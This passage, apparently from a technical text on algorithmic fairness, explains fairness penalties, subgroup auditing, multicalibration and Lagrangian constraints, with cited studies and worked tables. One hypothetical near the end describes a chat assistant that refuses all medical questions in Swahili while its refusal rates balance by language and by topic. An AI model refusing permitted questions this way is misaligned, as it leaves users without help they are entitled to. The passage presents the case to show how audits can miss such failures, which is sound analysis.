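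Song and colleagues also tried their method on 150,000 consumer credit records, comparing borrowers under 25 with older ones. They aimed for equal opportunity, which here meant detecting defaulters at the same rate in both age groups. A standard classifier that gave equal weight to missed defaulters and false alarms failed to detect any defaulters in either group, so it met equal opportunity perfectly. When the researchers gave a missed defaulter four times the weight of a false alarm, the classifier caught 36% of defaulters, but the detection rates for the two age groups differed by 12.7 points.

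### No errors, no gap

A classifier has no gap in error rates between groups if it is wrong about every defaulter or right about everybody. Overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly, are routinely right about everybody, but only in that data. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects MinDiff, the main fairness penalty in the Responsible AI toolkit of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library.

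MinDiff aims at equal opportunity. It compares the whole distribution of the model's scores in one group with the distribution in the other, using only examples that truly belong to the positive class. This is stricter than comparing averages. In the second row of the earlier table, the two groups' scores have the same average but are spread very differently, and this kind of penalty would detect the difference. But once a network has memorised its training data, it gives nearly every positive example in both groups a score close to 1. The two distributions then coincide, so the penalty is zero and increasing λ has no effect.

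Veldanda and colleagues used two sets of images. One, Waterbirds, consists of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but a minority have the wrong background. The model has to recognise waterbirds, and the background serves as the protected attribute. The training set contains 4,795 images. The researchers took features from a ready-made image network, randomly transformed them into between 10 and 10,000 new features, and trained a simple classifier on these. With about 400 features or more, the classifier could fit the training set without error.

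In the CelebA experiment, the model predicts whether the person in a photograph is blond, and the protected attribute is gender. Blond people appear in 15% of the 202,599 photographs, and only 6% of those blond people are men, so an ordinary model misses blond men far more often than blond women. The team varied the width of a deep network, meaning the number of channels in its first block, from 1 to 64. At widths of about 11 and above, the network could fit the training data perfectly.

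On Waterbirds, a heavier penalty substantially reduced the gap in false negative rates for small models and did nothing for large ones. The figures for CelebA, measured on test images and averaged over ten runs, follow the same pattern less cleanly:

| Width | Fits training data perfectly? | False negative gap, no penalty | False negative gap, λ = 1.5 | Test error, no penalty | Test error, λ = 1.5 |
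|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 points | 37.1 points | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 7 | no | 47.4 | 43.1 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 9 | no | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 13 | yes | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 19 | yes | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The penalty made only the smallest network much fairer, and still left it with a gap of 37 points. In the widest network, the penalty raised the error by 0.4 points and barely improved fairness.

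In the training curves, the gap between the groups starts small because an untrained network guesses, and its guesses are equally bad for both groups. In the large CelebA network, the task loss reaches zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps. The gap on the training images disappears at the same time, so neither the task loss nor the penalty can fall any further. In the small network, the gap on the training images stays above zero, so the penalty continues to affect training. A developer who looked only at the training figures would conclude that the large network was fairer.

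As Veldanda and colleagues note, demographic parity avoids this failure because a perfect fit does not generally satisfy it. When base rates differ between groups, as they do for the lender, a model that reproduces every training label still has an approval gap, and the penalty still pushes training to reduce it. But if both groups in the training data repaid equally often, a model that memorised the labels would satisfy demographic parity on that data, regardless of its approval rates for new applicants.

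A small approval gap in the training data also does not guarantee a small gap elsewhere. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) bounds the difference between the two gaps. The bound remains useful as the dataset grows only if neither group shrinks towards nothing and the information the model carries about its training sample grows more slowly than the sample, which is not the case for a model that has memorised its data.

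### Keeping the penalty switched on

If the trouble starts when the task loss reaches zero, an obvious response is to keep it above zero. One candidate was a smaller batch size, meaning fewer examples per update, which makes training noisier and delays a perfect fit. Veldanda and colleagues warn in their paper's summary that MinDiff is very sensitive to batch size in small models, but their detailed results are narrower. Cutting the batch from 128 images to 32 or 8 helped only models near the size at which a perfect fit becomes possible, apparently because it raised that size slightly.

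Three other remedies were more effective. Early stopping ends training when the loss on separate validation data begins to rise. Weight decay adds the usual penalty on large parameters. Flooding sets a floor for the task loss, such as 0.1, and reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below it. The loss then hovers around the floor, and the model never fits its training data perfectly.

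To compare the remedies, the researchers gave each trained model separate cut-offs for the two groups, chosen to keep the false negative gap within 10 points, and then measured the error that remained. These are the results for CelebA:

| Training method | Error at width 5 | Error at width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| MinDiff with mild weight decay | 5.8% | 5.1% |
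| MinDiff with early stopping | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| MinDiff with flooding at 0.1 | 6.3% | 4.7% |

With early stopping or flooding, the wide network did better than any version of the narrow one. But the remedies' effects varied by dataset. Making weight decay a hundred times stronger raised the wide network's error to 6.6%, while on Waterbirds, weight decay and early stopping worked well and flooding helped only slightly. Early stopping also depended on which loss the researchers monitored. When they used the total loss, including the penalty, instead of the task loss, the wide network's error was 6.8%.

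These numbers support the penalty only indirectly. The separate cut-offs closed most of the gap in every row, and MinDiff on its own did worse than no penalty. The comparison also lacks a model with flooding or early stopping but without MinDiff, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

### Too few people with known group membership

A model can also memorise the examples used to compute the penalty without memorising those used to learn the task. Lenders and websites often don't know the race or sex of most of their customers, so they can compute a fairness penalty only for the few who have disclosed it. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) reproduced this situation with the Adult records. They trained a neural network on the full training set to predict income, but revealed the sex of only 0.1% of the people in it, a few dozen. MinDiff, set here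 to equalise false positive rates between men and women, could use only those people's records.

The penalty soon vanished on the training data, but the gap in false positive rates on test data kept growing as training went on. The penalty covered so few people that the network could apparently satisfy it by changing how it treated those individuals, without changing how it treated men and women in general. When the researchers revealed everyone's sex, the gap was low on both training and test data.

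Early stopping works less well here, because a network stopped early enough to keep the penalty effective may not have learned to predict income properly. With 0.1% of the labels, MinDiff struggled even with a well-timed stop to beat a crude alternative, which takes an ordinary model's predictions and replaces a random share of them with the favourable outcome. Ţifrea and colleagues got better results by training the predictor first and then fitting a small correction to its scores using the same penalty. They also cite an earlier experiment with group labels for 10% of the data, in which fairness methods did not fail to a comparable degree, so the shortage has to be severe to cause this much damage.

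### New places and later years

In these experiments, the test data come from the same source as the training data. A lender who opens a branch in another city faces a harder problem, because the applicants there may differ from those in the training data. How they differ determines which fairness criterion the model still meets.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers the case where base rates within groups change but people with a given outcome look the same to the model as before. It proves that a model that satisfied equalized odds before the change still satisfies it exactly afterwards, but can stop satisfying some other criteria. In the loan example, suppose a recession reduces the share of group A's applicants who would repay from 50% to 30%. The model still approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. But its approval rate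 in group A drops from 50% to 38%, and the share of those approvals that are correct drops from 80% to 63%. A lender who had equalised either figure between the groups would now have a gap, even though the model had not changed.

In theory, a change in the mix of groups is more benign. If the applicants within each group stay the same, so does each group's approval rate, and a model that satisfies demographic parity approves the same share of people overall whatever the mix. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, checked this with US census survey data on income, training models on data from California and testing them on 11 other states. Models trained under a fairness constraint and models with post-processing both had a lower overall rate of positive predictions than intended in states with a larger share of white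 residents. The mix should have made no difference, so something else had changed. The overall rate doesn't show whether the groups' rates moved apart or whether people in those states differ from Californians in ways that lower the rate for every group.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports a similar experiment on predicting who has public health insurance. The models were again trained on Californian data, then tested on eight states including California. Three existing fairness methods gave almost the same results as an ordinary classifier in every state, so they had added little fairness in California that could be lost elsewhere. The paper's own method came closest to equal opportunity in all eight states, but it predicted less well in Florida, Georgia and Texas, whose populations differed most from the others.

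Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested fairness methods across hospitals and years, using models that predict which heart failure patients will die in hospital. They trained one set of models on a Boston hospital's records from 2011 to 2019 and another on Stanford's from 2016 to 2019, then tested both sets on 37,008 Stanford hospitalisations from 2021 to 2024. To help smaller racial and ethnic groups, they gave those groups' records more weight, repeated them, or generated artificial ones, rather than adding a penalty to the training objective.

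None of this consistently improved how well the models ranked patients by risk within each group, and in some cases it did harm. With a cut-off of 50%, extra weight or repetition helped simple models trained on the Boston data identify up to 3 percentage points more of the deaths in some groups, but the gain disappeared when the researchers chose the cut-off for accuracy. Part of the difficulty is that the Boston data contained only 45 hospitalisations of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, compared with 29,614 of white patients. Giving those 45 records as much total weight as the white patients' records makes the model fit them more closely, but it adds no information about the 1,053 hospitalisations from the same group in the later Stanford data.

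## Groups and harms the penalty does not name

Even a penalty that works as intended on new applicants closes gaps only between the groups it compares. For example, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) imagines a population divided evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women.

### A classifier that passes by race and by sex

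With 100 applicants in each of the four groups, the acceptances look like this:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| Both races | 100 of 200 = 50% | 100 of 200 = 50% | 200 of 400 = 50% |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, but it accepts no black women. If half the people in each of the four groups would repay a loan, it also satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex.

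A model can pass both tests and still accept black men and black women at very different rates. Let the acceptance rates be a for black men, b for black women, c for white men and d for white women. Parity by race requires a + b = c + d, and parity by sex requires a + c = b + d. Adding the equations gives a = d, and then b = c. Black men must therefore have the same acceptance rate as white women, and black women the same rate as white men, but the difference between a and b can be anything from −100 to 100 percentage points. If a developer penalises only the race gap and the sex gap, the task loss alone determines that difference.

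Kearns and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for when a classifier appears fair on each listed group but treats some combination of them very differently. A lender who wanted to exclude black women could do this deliberately, balancing the totals by accepting more people from other groups. It can also happen by accident, because training will produce such a pattern whenever it lowers the task loss.

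Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, use the COMPAS records to show that a narrow penalty can easily miss other disparities. When they penalised only the difference between white defendants and everyone else, that difference shrank, but average predictions still differed between men and women and among the ethnic groups combined as "everyone else". They then applied a single penalty to all the protected attributes at once, based on distance covariance. This statistic grows when people who differ in their protected attributes also tend to differ in their predictions, and it is zero only when the predictions are independent of the protected attributes taken together. Average predictions became similar across every combination of sex and ethnicity, though accuracy fell somewhat.

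### Why a longer list of groups only partly helps

The obvious remedy is to add combined groups, such as black women and white men, to the list, which is easy with two attributes but gets harder with each one added. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) considers a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which make 2,520 combinations before sex or age is included.

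Most of these subgroups will be tiny. A lender with 25,200 applicants would have ten per combination on average, and an approval rate based on ten people can easily be off by 16 percentage points by chance. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises only subgroups above a chosen size. Its bound on the measurement error suggests that the number of groups matters much less than the size of the smallest one. Going from a thousand groups to a million raises the bound's main term by less than half, whereas shrinking the smallest group from 1,000 people to 10 makes that term ten times as large.

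Leaving out small subgroups can also hide gaps between large groups. If a company divided its customers into 1,024 subgroups and found all of them too small to include, its penalty would not count even a large gap between men and women. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adding the broad groups back. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) does the same for clustering, in which a program sorts people into groups without any known right answer.

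Kearns and colleagues deal with small subgroups by weighting each gap by size. For acceptance rates, they define the unfairness to a subgroup as

unfairness = (subgroup's share of the population) × (difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate)

In the example, black women have a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5, so the unfairness is 0.125. For false positives, the share counts only members of the subgroup who don't have the outcome, and the gap is in false positive rates. A classifier is fair at level γ (gamma) if no subgroup exceeds γ. Multiplying by the share makes the measure statistically reliable, but a subgroup with 1% of the population can never score above 0.01, however badly the classifier treats it.

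### Why auditing is a learning problem

A program that can't check every subgroup has to search for the worst one. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, an algorithm looks for the rule in some family that best predicts a set of labels, without assuming that any rule in the family is exactly right. In the weak version, it only has to predict somewhat better than a coin flip when some rule in the family predicts clearly better than a coin flip.

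The two problems are connected because unequal treatment makes decisions predictable from protected attributes. Suppose someone guesses "rejected" for every black woman in the example and "accepted" for everyone else. The guess is right for three of the four groups, or 75% of people. When a classifier accepts half the population, the accuracy of such a guess is always 0.5 plus twice the unfairness, here 0.5 + 2 × 0.125. An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. If the second model does better than chance, its predictions identify a subgroup that the classifier treats differently.

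Learning theory shows that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do in a reasonable time, no algorithm can solve this task quickly on every dataset, even for subgroups as simple as "black, female and over 60". The four-group example helps show why. Race alone and sex alone each predict the decisions no better than a coin flip, so when a search adds one attribute at a time, the first gives no sign that adding the other will help.

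However, these results concern the worst possible dataset, and a real one may be much easier. Developers routinely get good predictions from logistic regression and neural networks without any guarantee that these methods will work. The equivalence holds for each dataset, so a method that predicts a lender's decisions well on the lender's own data also works well for auditing them on that data.

Finding no unequally treated subgroup in the data is weaker evidence than finding one, because the auditor's method may not be good enough to detect it. Linear regression, which Kearns and colleagues use as their auditor, would find nothing in their own four-group example, because neither race nor sex on its own is correlated with the decisions. To detect the unequal treatment, the regression would need an input that combines race and sex.

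### The learner and the auditor

Once a program can find a badly treated subgroup, the developer can penalise it without having listed it beforehand. Kearns and colleagues set this up as a game between two programs, a learner that trains classifiers and an auditor that searches for subgroups. In their experiments, which concern false positives, it goes as follows:

1. The learner trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible, with no fairness penalty.
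2. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness. If the unfairness is above γ, the auditor places a penalty of fixed weight C on that subgroup. Otherwise it adds nothing.
3. The learner trains a new classifier on the errors plus the average of all the auditor's penalties so far. If a subgroup's false positive rate was too high, each false positive in that subgroup now costs more, and each one elsewhere costs slightly less.
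4. The auditor examines the whole collection of classifiers, as if the decision-maker drew one at random for each person, and searches again. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, often thousands of times.

The result is the whole collection of classifiers rather than the last one in it. If a lender mixed the classifier that accepts black men and white women in equal parts with one that accepts black women and white men, every group would have an acceptance rate of 50%, although each classifier alone is as unfair as possible. The lender would have to choose a classifier at random for each applicant, because choosing one and using it all year would bring back the original problem.

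In theory, if both programs always find the best move, the collection's error approaches the lowest possible at fairness level γ, and its unfairness exceeds γ by at most about 1/C. The experiments used C = 10, which allows an excess of 0.1. The ordinary classifier's unfairness was only about 0.03, so this bound is too loose to be useful here, and the case for the method depends on the experimental results.

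### What the game achieved on real data

Their first test used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 US communities with 122 features. The model predicts whether a community is among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a model that always predicts "no" has an error of 0.30. They treated 18 features as protected, most of which describe the racial make-up of the population and the police, or the incomes of different racial groups. The auditor could define a subgroup by applying a cut-off to any weighted sum of these features.

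Kearns and colleagues varied γ to get different trade-offs between error and unfairness. These ranged from an error of about 0.12 with unfairness of 0.025 to an error of about 0.21 with no unfairness, which loses half of the model's advantage over always answering "no". The middle of the range looks better. In a follow-up on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), unfairness on the original dataset fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

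Multiplied by the number of records, an unfairness of 0.026 means that the worst-treated subgroup had about 52 more or fewer false positives than it would have had at the overall rate. The compromise reduced this difference to fewer than 10 but added about 80 errors across the whole dataset.

In the follow-up, the researchers also asked whether gerrymandering happens when nobody intends it. They trained models to equalise false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then audited the models for unfairness to subgroups.

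| Dataset | Records | Protected features | Subgroup fairness after training on single attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | much worse than with the game, especially at strict settings |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | almost as good as with the game |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | considerably worse |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | worse, with no clear relation to single-attribute fairness |

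On three of the four datasets, reducing unfairness on single attributes also reduced it for subgroups, though on two of them by less than the game did. The exception was Student, where the remaining subgroup unfairness was small. Training on single attributes brought it down to 0.002 at best, which amounts to less than one student in the dataset's 396 records. The game reached zero with a smaller increase in error.

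There are two reasons for caution. The game had not converged on the Adult dataset after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured everything on the training data, so the results don't show how fair the models would be to new people or communities.

The auditor could also have missed something, so Kearns and colleagues checked it by brute force. They cut the protected features in Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and examined a grid of 400 subgroups. At the start, 61% of these had unfairness above 0.02. Mostly white communities were at first more likely than others to get a false "high crime" label, but by the seventh round the bias had reversed. After 1,301 rounds, no subgroup on the grid had unfairness above 0.0028. This is good evidence that the auditor works with two protected features, but the same check isn't possible with eighteen.

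### Multicalibration

Predicted probabilities can hide the same pattern as yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model gives 400 loan applicants a 0.7 probability of repaying, and that 100 of them are black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. 90 of the black men and 90 of the white women repay, but only 50 of the black women and 50 of the white men. The prediction is correct on average for each race and each sex, because 70% of the people in each repay. But it is 20 points too low for black men and 20 points too high for black women.

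*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a guarantee against this, called multicalibration. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. In symbols, for every score v and every group in the collection,

E[h(x) × (f(x) − y) | f(x) = v] ≈ 0

where f(x) is a person's score, y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, and h(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

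The original method takes a finished model, searches for a group and a score at which the predictions are wrong on average, corrects them, and repeats. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error. For example, lowering the black women's score from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the error for that group from 0.29 to 0.25. Since squared error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually end. As *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out, multicalibration need not increase the expected loss if the model is allowed to become more complex. This is an advantage over a parity penalty, but multicalibration does not equalise approval rates or error rates, and finding miscalibrated groups is the same kind of learning problem as subgroup auditing.

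Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset. On tables of personal data, the algorithms usually did little to improve simple neural networks' calibration in their worst group. On one US medical survey, an ordinary network had a worst-group calibration error of 0.086. One algorithm lowered it to 0.076, a change within the noise, while the original method raised it to 0.104 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

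Multicalibration worked better on images and text. On a set of medical images, it cut the worst-group error from 0.07 to 0.02. But some of the benefit may come from calibration in general. On a dataset of online comments, multicalibration reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts scores without using group information, reduced it to 0.032.

The largest deployment is at Meta. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that few developers used earlier methods partly because they had to specify the groups, which they often hadn't chosen yet or which changed with law and policy. MCGrad requires only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on these features and the model's own prediction, so the trees can find regions where the prediction is wrong, and repeats this until the loss on separate data stops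 falling.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by an average of 56%, measured over a very large set of possible groups. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, it reduced the error by 54%, compared with 51% for a rival method that had access to the list. Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed the standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. Those tests compared overall predictive performance, so they show that multicalibration can be worth using, but not that particular groups were better off.

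In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove that methods built like MCGrad can protect the worst-off group, not just the average one, if the models they train at each step are flexible enough. Data remain a constraint, though. They note that this doesn't necessarily require less data than the usual methods, which need about sixteen times as many examples to halve the permitted error.

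### Who decides which groups count

No search can cover every possible group, and only a perfect model could be fair to all of them. The lender in the original example rejected 14 people who would have repaid. As a group, those 14 have an acceptance rate of zero, compared with 80% for everyone who would have repaid. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that any imperfect classifier is unfair in this sense to the people it misclassifies, and Hansen and colleagues make the same point about multicalibration.

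Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to large subgroups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes. This makes statistical sense, but someone has to choose the attributes. In their experiment they protected eighteen features related to race and none related to sex, and they say that other features arguably belonged on the list. The choice can determine who is protected. Facebook's hate-speech rules, which ProPublica reported on in 2017, protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes. They covered white men but not black children, because age was not on the list.

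*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* objects that it is unclear where to stop dividing groups into smaller ones, and that nobody has given an adequate moral reason for stopping at broad ones. Sample size sets a practical limit because it determines which groups a developer can measure, but a group of forty people may have a stronger claim to protection than one of forty thousand.

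### Refusals that balance by language and by topic

The same arithmetic applies to systems that don't classify people. Suppose a company trains a chat assistant in ten languages and penalises differences in its refusal rate between languages and between ten topics. Users ask the same number of questions in each combination of language and topic.

| | Medical questions | Each of the nine other topics | All topics |
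|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 100% refused | 0% | 10% |
| Each of the nine other languages | 0% | 11.1% | 10% |
| All languages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both penalties are zero, yet the assistant refuses every medical question in Swahili. An auditor that searched all 100 combinations of language and topic would find the problem, but a limit of γ = 0.01 would allow it. Medical questions in Swahili are 1% of the total and their refusal rate is 90 percentage points above average, so the unfairness is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

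The company could lower the limit or penalise refusals of Swahili medical questions directly. The assistant might then answer those questions but often give the wrong dose. Refusal rates could be equal across all 100 combinations, and no search of those rates would reveal the wrong doses.

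## Choosing the penalty weight, or setting a constraint instead

After choosing a measure and a list of groups, a developer still has to choose λ. Often the developer already knows what result would be acceptable, such as an approval gap of no more than 10 percentage points, and cares about λ only as a means to it. In some cases, though, no value of λ produces that result.

### When one weight can do the job

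Suppose the best models available to the lender lie on a smooth curve:

task loss = 0.14 + (0.30 − gap)²

The curve passes through both of the lender's original options. If the lender limits the gap to 0.10, the lowest task loss it can achieve is 0.18. Tightening the limit to 0.09 raises this to about 0.184, so near that point the lowest achievable task loss rises by roughly 0.4 units for each unit the limit is tightened. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit.

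A penalty produces the same model as the constraint if λ equals the rate at which the loss rises as the limit on the gap is tightened. The total loss is then 0.14 + (0.30 − gap)² + λ × gap, which is lowest when the gap is 0.30 − λ/2. At λ = 0.4 the gap is the intended 0.10. Raising λ slightly, to 0.44, reduces the gap to 0.08.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that a penalty with this weight recovers the constrained solution in convex problems. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a function has no separate valleys, so any flat point is at its lowest value. The theorem doesn't make the right weight easy to find, because developers generally learn the multiplier only by solving the constrained problem.

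### A target that no weight can reach

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the guarantee fails. Ramirez and colleagues show how with a model that has one parameter, x, between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). The task loss is cos x, which falls from 1 to 0 as x increases, and the quantity to be limited is sin x, which rises from 0 to 1. If sin x stands for an ethical failing and the limit is 0.6, the best permitted model has x ≈ 0.64, where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. The multiplier is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

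With a penalty in place of the limit, training minimises cos x + λ sin x:

| λ | Total with no failing (x = 0) | Total at the limit (x ≈ 0.64) | Total with the limit ignored (x = π/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.50 |

No penalty weight gives the desired model the lowest total. Every weight below 1 leads to the model that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 leads to the model with no failing and the worst possible task loss. At λ = 0.75, the weight that the convex theory recommends, the total has zero slope at the desired model, but it is at its highest value in the range there.

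The cosine example differs from the lending curve because its first reductions require the largest sacrifice in the main objective. For the lender, each further reduction in the gap requires a larger sacrifice than the last, so training stops when the sacrifice per unit of reduction reaches λ. In the cosine example, the sacrifice per unit falls as the failing shrinks. A weight large enough to justify the first reductions therefore justifies the rest, so if any reduction is worthwhile, so is reducing the failing to zero.

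A small change in weight can produce a large change in behaviour here. A developer who tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would see no effect and might conclude that the penalty doesn't work. Raising the weight from 0.99 to 1.01 would then remove the failing completely, along with all of the model's ability at its task. Lowering the weight again might not undo the change. Gradient descent only moves in directions that lower the total, and at x = 0 the total rises as x increases under any positive weight, so a model that reached x = 0 under a weight of 1.5 would stay there if the developer continued training at 0.5.

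Even with a fixed weight, gradient descent can reach opposite results depending on where it starts. With λ = 0.75, it goes to x = 0 if it starts below 0.64 and to x = π/2 if it starts above.

The simplified lender with penalties on two plain gaps jumped from one extreme to the other as the weight rose, but a one-parameter example can't show how common such jumps are. With the prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues, the gap closed gradually. A developer can't tell in advance which pattern a new model will follow.

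The failure also depends on penalizing every unit of the failing. Ramirez and colleagues exempt the classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount above the limit. In the cosine example, a penalty of λ × (sin x − 0.6), applied only when sin x exceeds 0.6, makes the desired model the best one at any λ above 2. The desired model's total is 0.8, while the total for a model that ignores the limit is 0.4λ. But a developer must choose a limit before using such a penalty.

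### How much tuning a weight takes

When a suitable weight exists, the developer usually finds it by training the model repeatedly with different weights. Ramirez and colleagues show how much training this can take, using a network that recognises handwritten digits and is supposed to use no more than half of its parameters. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the parameters in use, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then tried a weight between these two, kept the part of the range that contained the target, and repeated. Five more rounds of training gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%.

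The fourth of these models had met the limit, and the fifth missed it by half a point, so a less exacting developer could have stopped sooner. The failed attempts took time but did little other harm, since every model classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly. The search also relied on heavier weights always giving smaller networks, whereas a heavier fairness penalty isn't guaranteed to make a model fairer. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), Khatti, Robinson and Curtis found that a heavier penalty sometimes left the model less fair on a dataset of law students. They attribute this to the optimisation problem becoming harder to solve.

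In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on artificial data with two equally common classes and wanted it to put 70% of cases in the first class. They tried 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100. At weights up to 1, the classifier put about 50% in the first class, as if there were no penalty. At weights of 4.6 and above, it put nearly everything there. Only one weight, 2.15, gave a result in between, at 76%. Each weight was about twice the one before, so other weights between 1 and 4.6 would probably give in-between results too, but a coarser search could have missed that range.

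Fairness penalties can have a narrow range too. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict income from US census data for Oklahoma. They used a penalty from the FAIRRET library to equalise accuracy between white and non-white people. An untrained network had a task loss of about 0.7.

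| Penalty weight | Task loss on validation data | Violation of the fairness limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

The first unit of weight halved the violation at no cost. By the fourth unit, the network had learned almost nothing about income.

A weight that works for one model may be wrong for the next because its effect depends on the scale and shape of both losses. Suppose that, as the gap closes, a second lender's task loss rises twice as much as the first lender's, so that its curve is 0.14 + 2(0.30 − gap)². The weight of 0.4 that gave the first lender a gap of 0.10 would give the second a gap of 0.20. Summing the task loss over 1,000 applicants instead of averaging it would make the same λ a thousand times weaker. Training settings can matter too, as MinDiff's sensitivity to batch size in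 small models suggests. A limit of 0.10 sets the same maximum gap for both lenders.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

Instead of guessing the multiplier, a developer can let training find it. The developer chooses a limit, starts λ at zero, and alternates between two updates:

1. Update the model's parameters by gradient descent on task loss + λ × (measured failing − limit).
2. Measure the failing again and update the weight: new λ = old λ + step size × (measured failing − limit). If the result is negative, set λ to zero.

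The weight rises as long as the failing exceeds the limit and falls when the model has room to spare. For the first lender, with a limit of 0.10, a step size of 1, and full retraining in every round, the method goes like this:

| Round | λ | Gap after training | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
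| 5 | 0.375 | 0.1125 | 0.0125 |

The excess halves each time, and λ approaches 0.4 without anyone calculating it. In practice, developers adjust λ during training instead of retraining from scratch. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, update the penalty weights after each pass through the training data. They developed their method for electricity grids and gas networks, where predictions have to respect physical limits, and also applied it to fairness. Researchers have since used adaptive penalty weights with language models.

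Ramirez and colleagues update λ at every training step, which added about 5% to the running time in the 70% classification task and under 2% in the digit task. The method requires choosing a step size, but a poor step size did less damage than a poor penalty weight. In the classification task, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried brought the share of cases put in the first class to within a quarter of a percentage point of 70%. With those step sizes, accuracy was about 80%, the best possible when a classifier has to put 70% of cases in a class that contains half of them.

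Adaptive weights don't solve the cosine problem by themselves. While the weight rises and falls, the model keeps moving towards one end of the range or the other, and the two swing around the right answer without settling on it. A known cure, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a second charge proportional to the square of the excess:

cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6) + (c/2)(sin x − 0.6)²

When c is above about 2, the extra term curves the function upwards near x ≈ 0.64, turning the maximum there into a local minimum, so nearby models move towards it. Using an equivalent update rule, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. However, the developer has to set another coefficient, and the guarantee applies only to models that start close enough to the solution.

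### Limits on actual decisions

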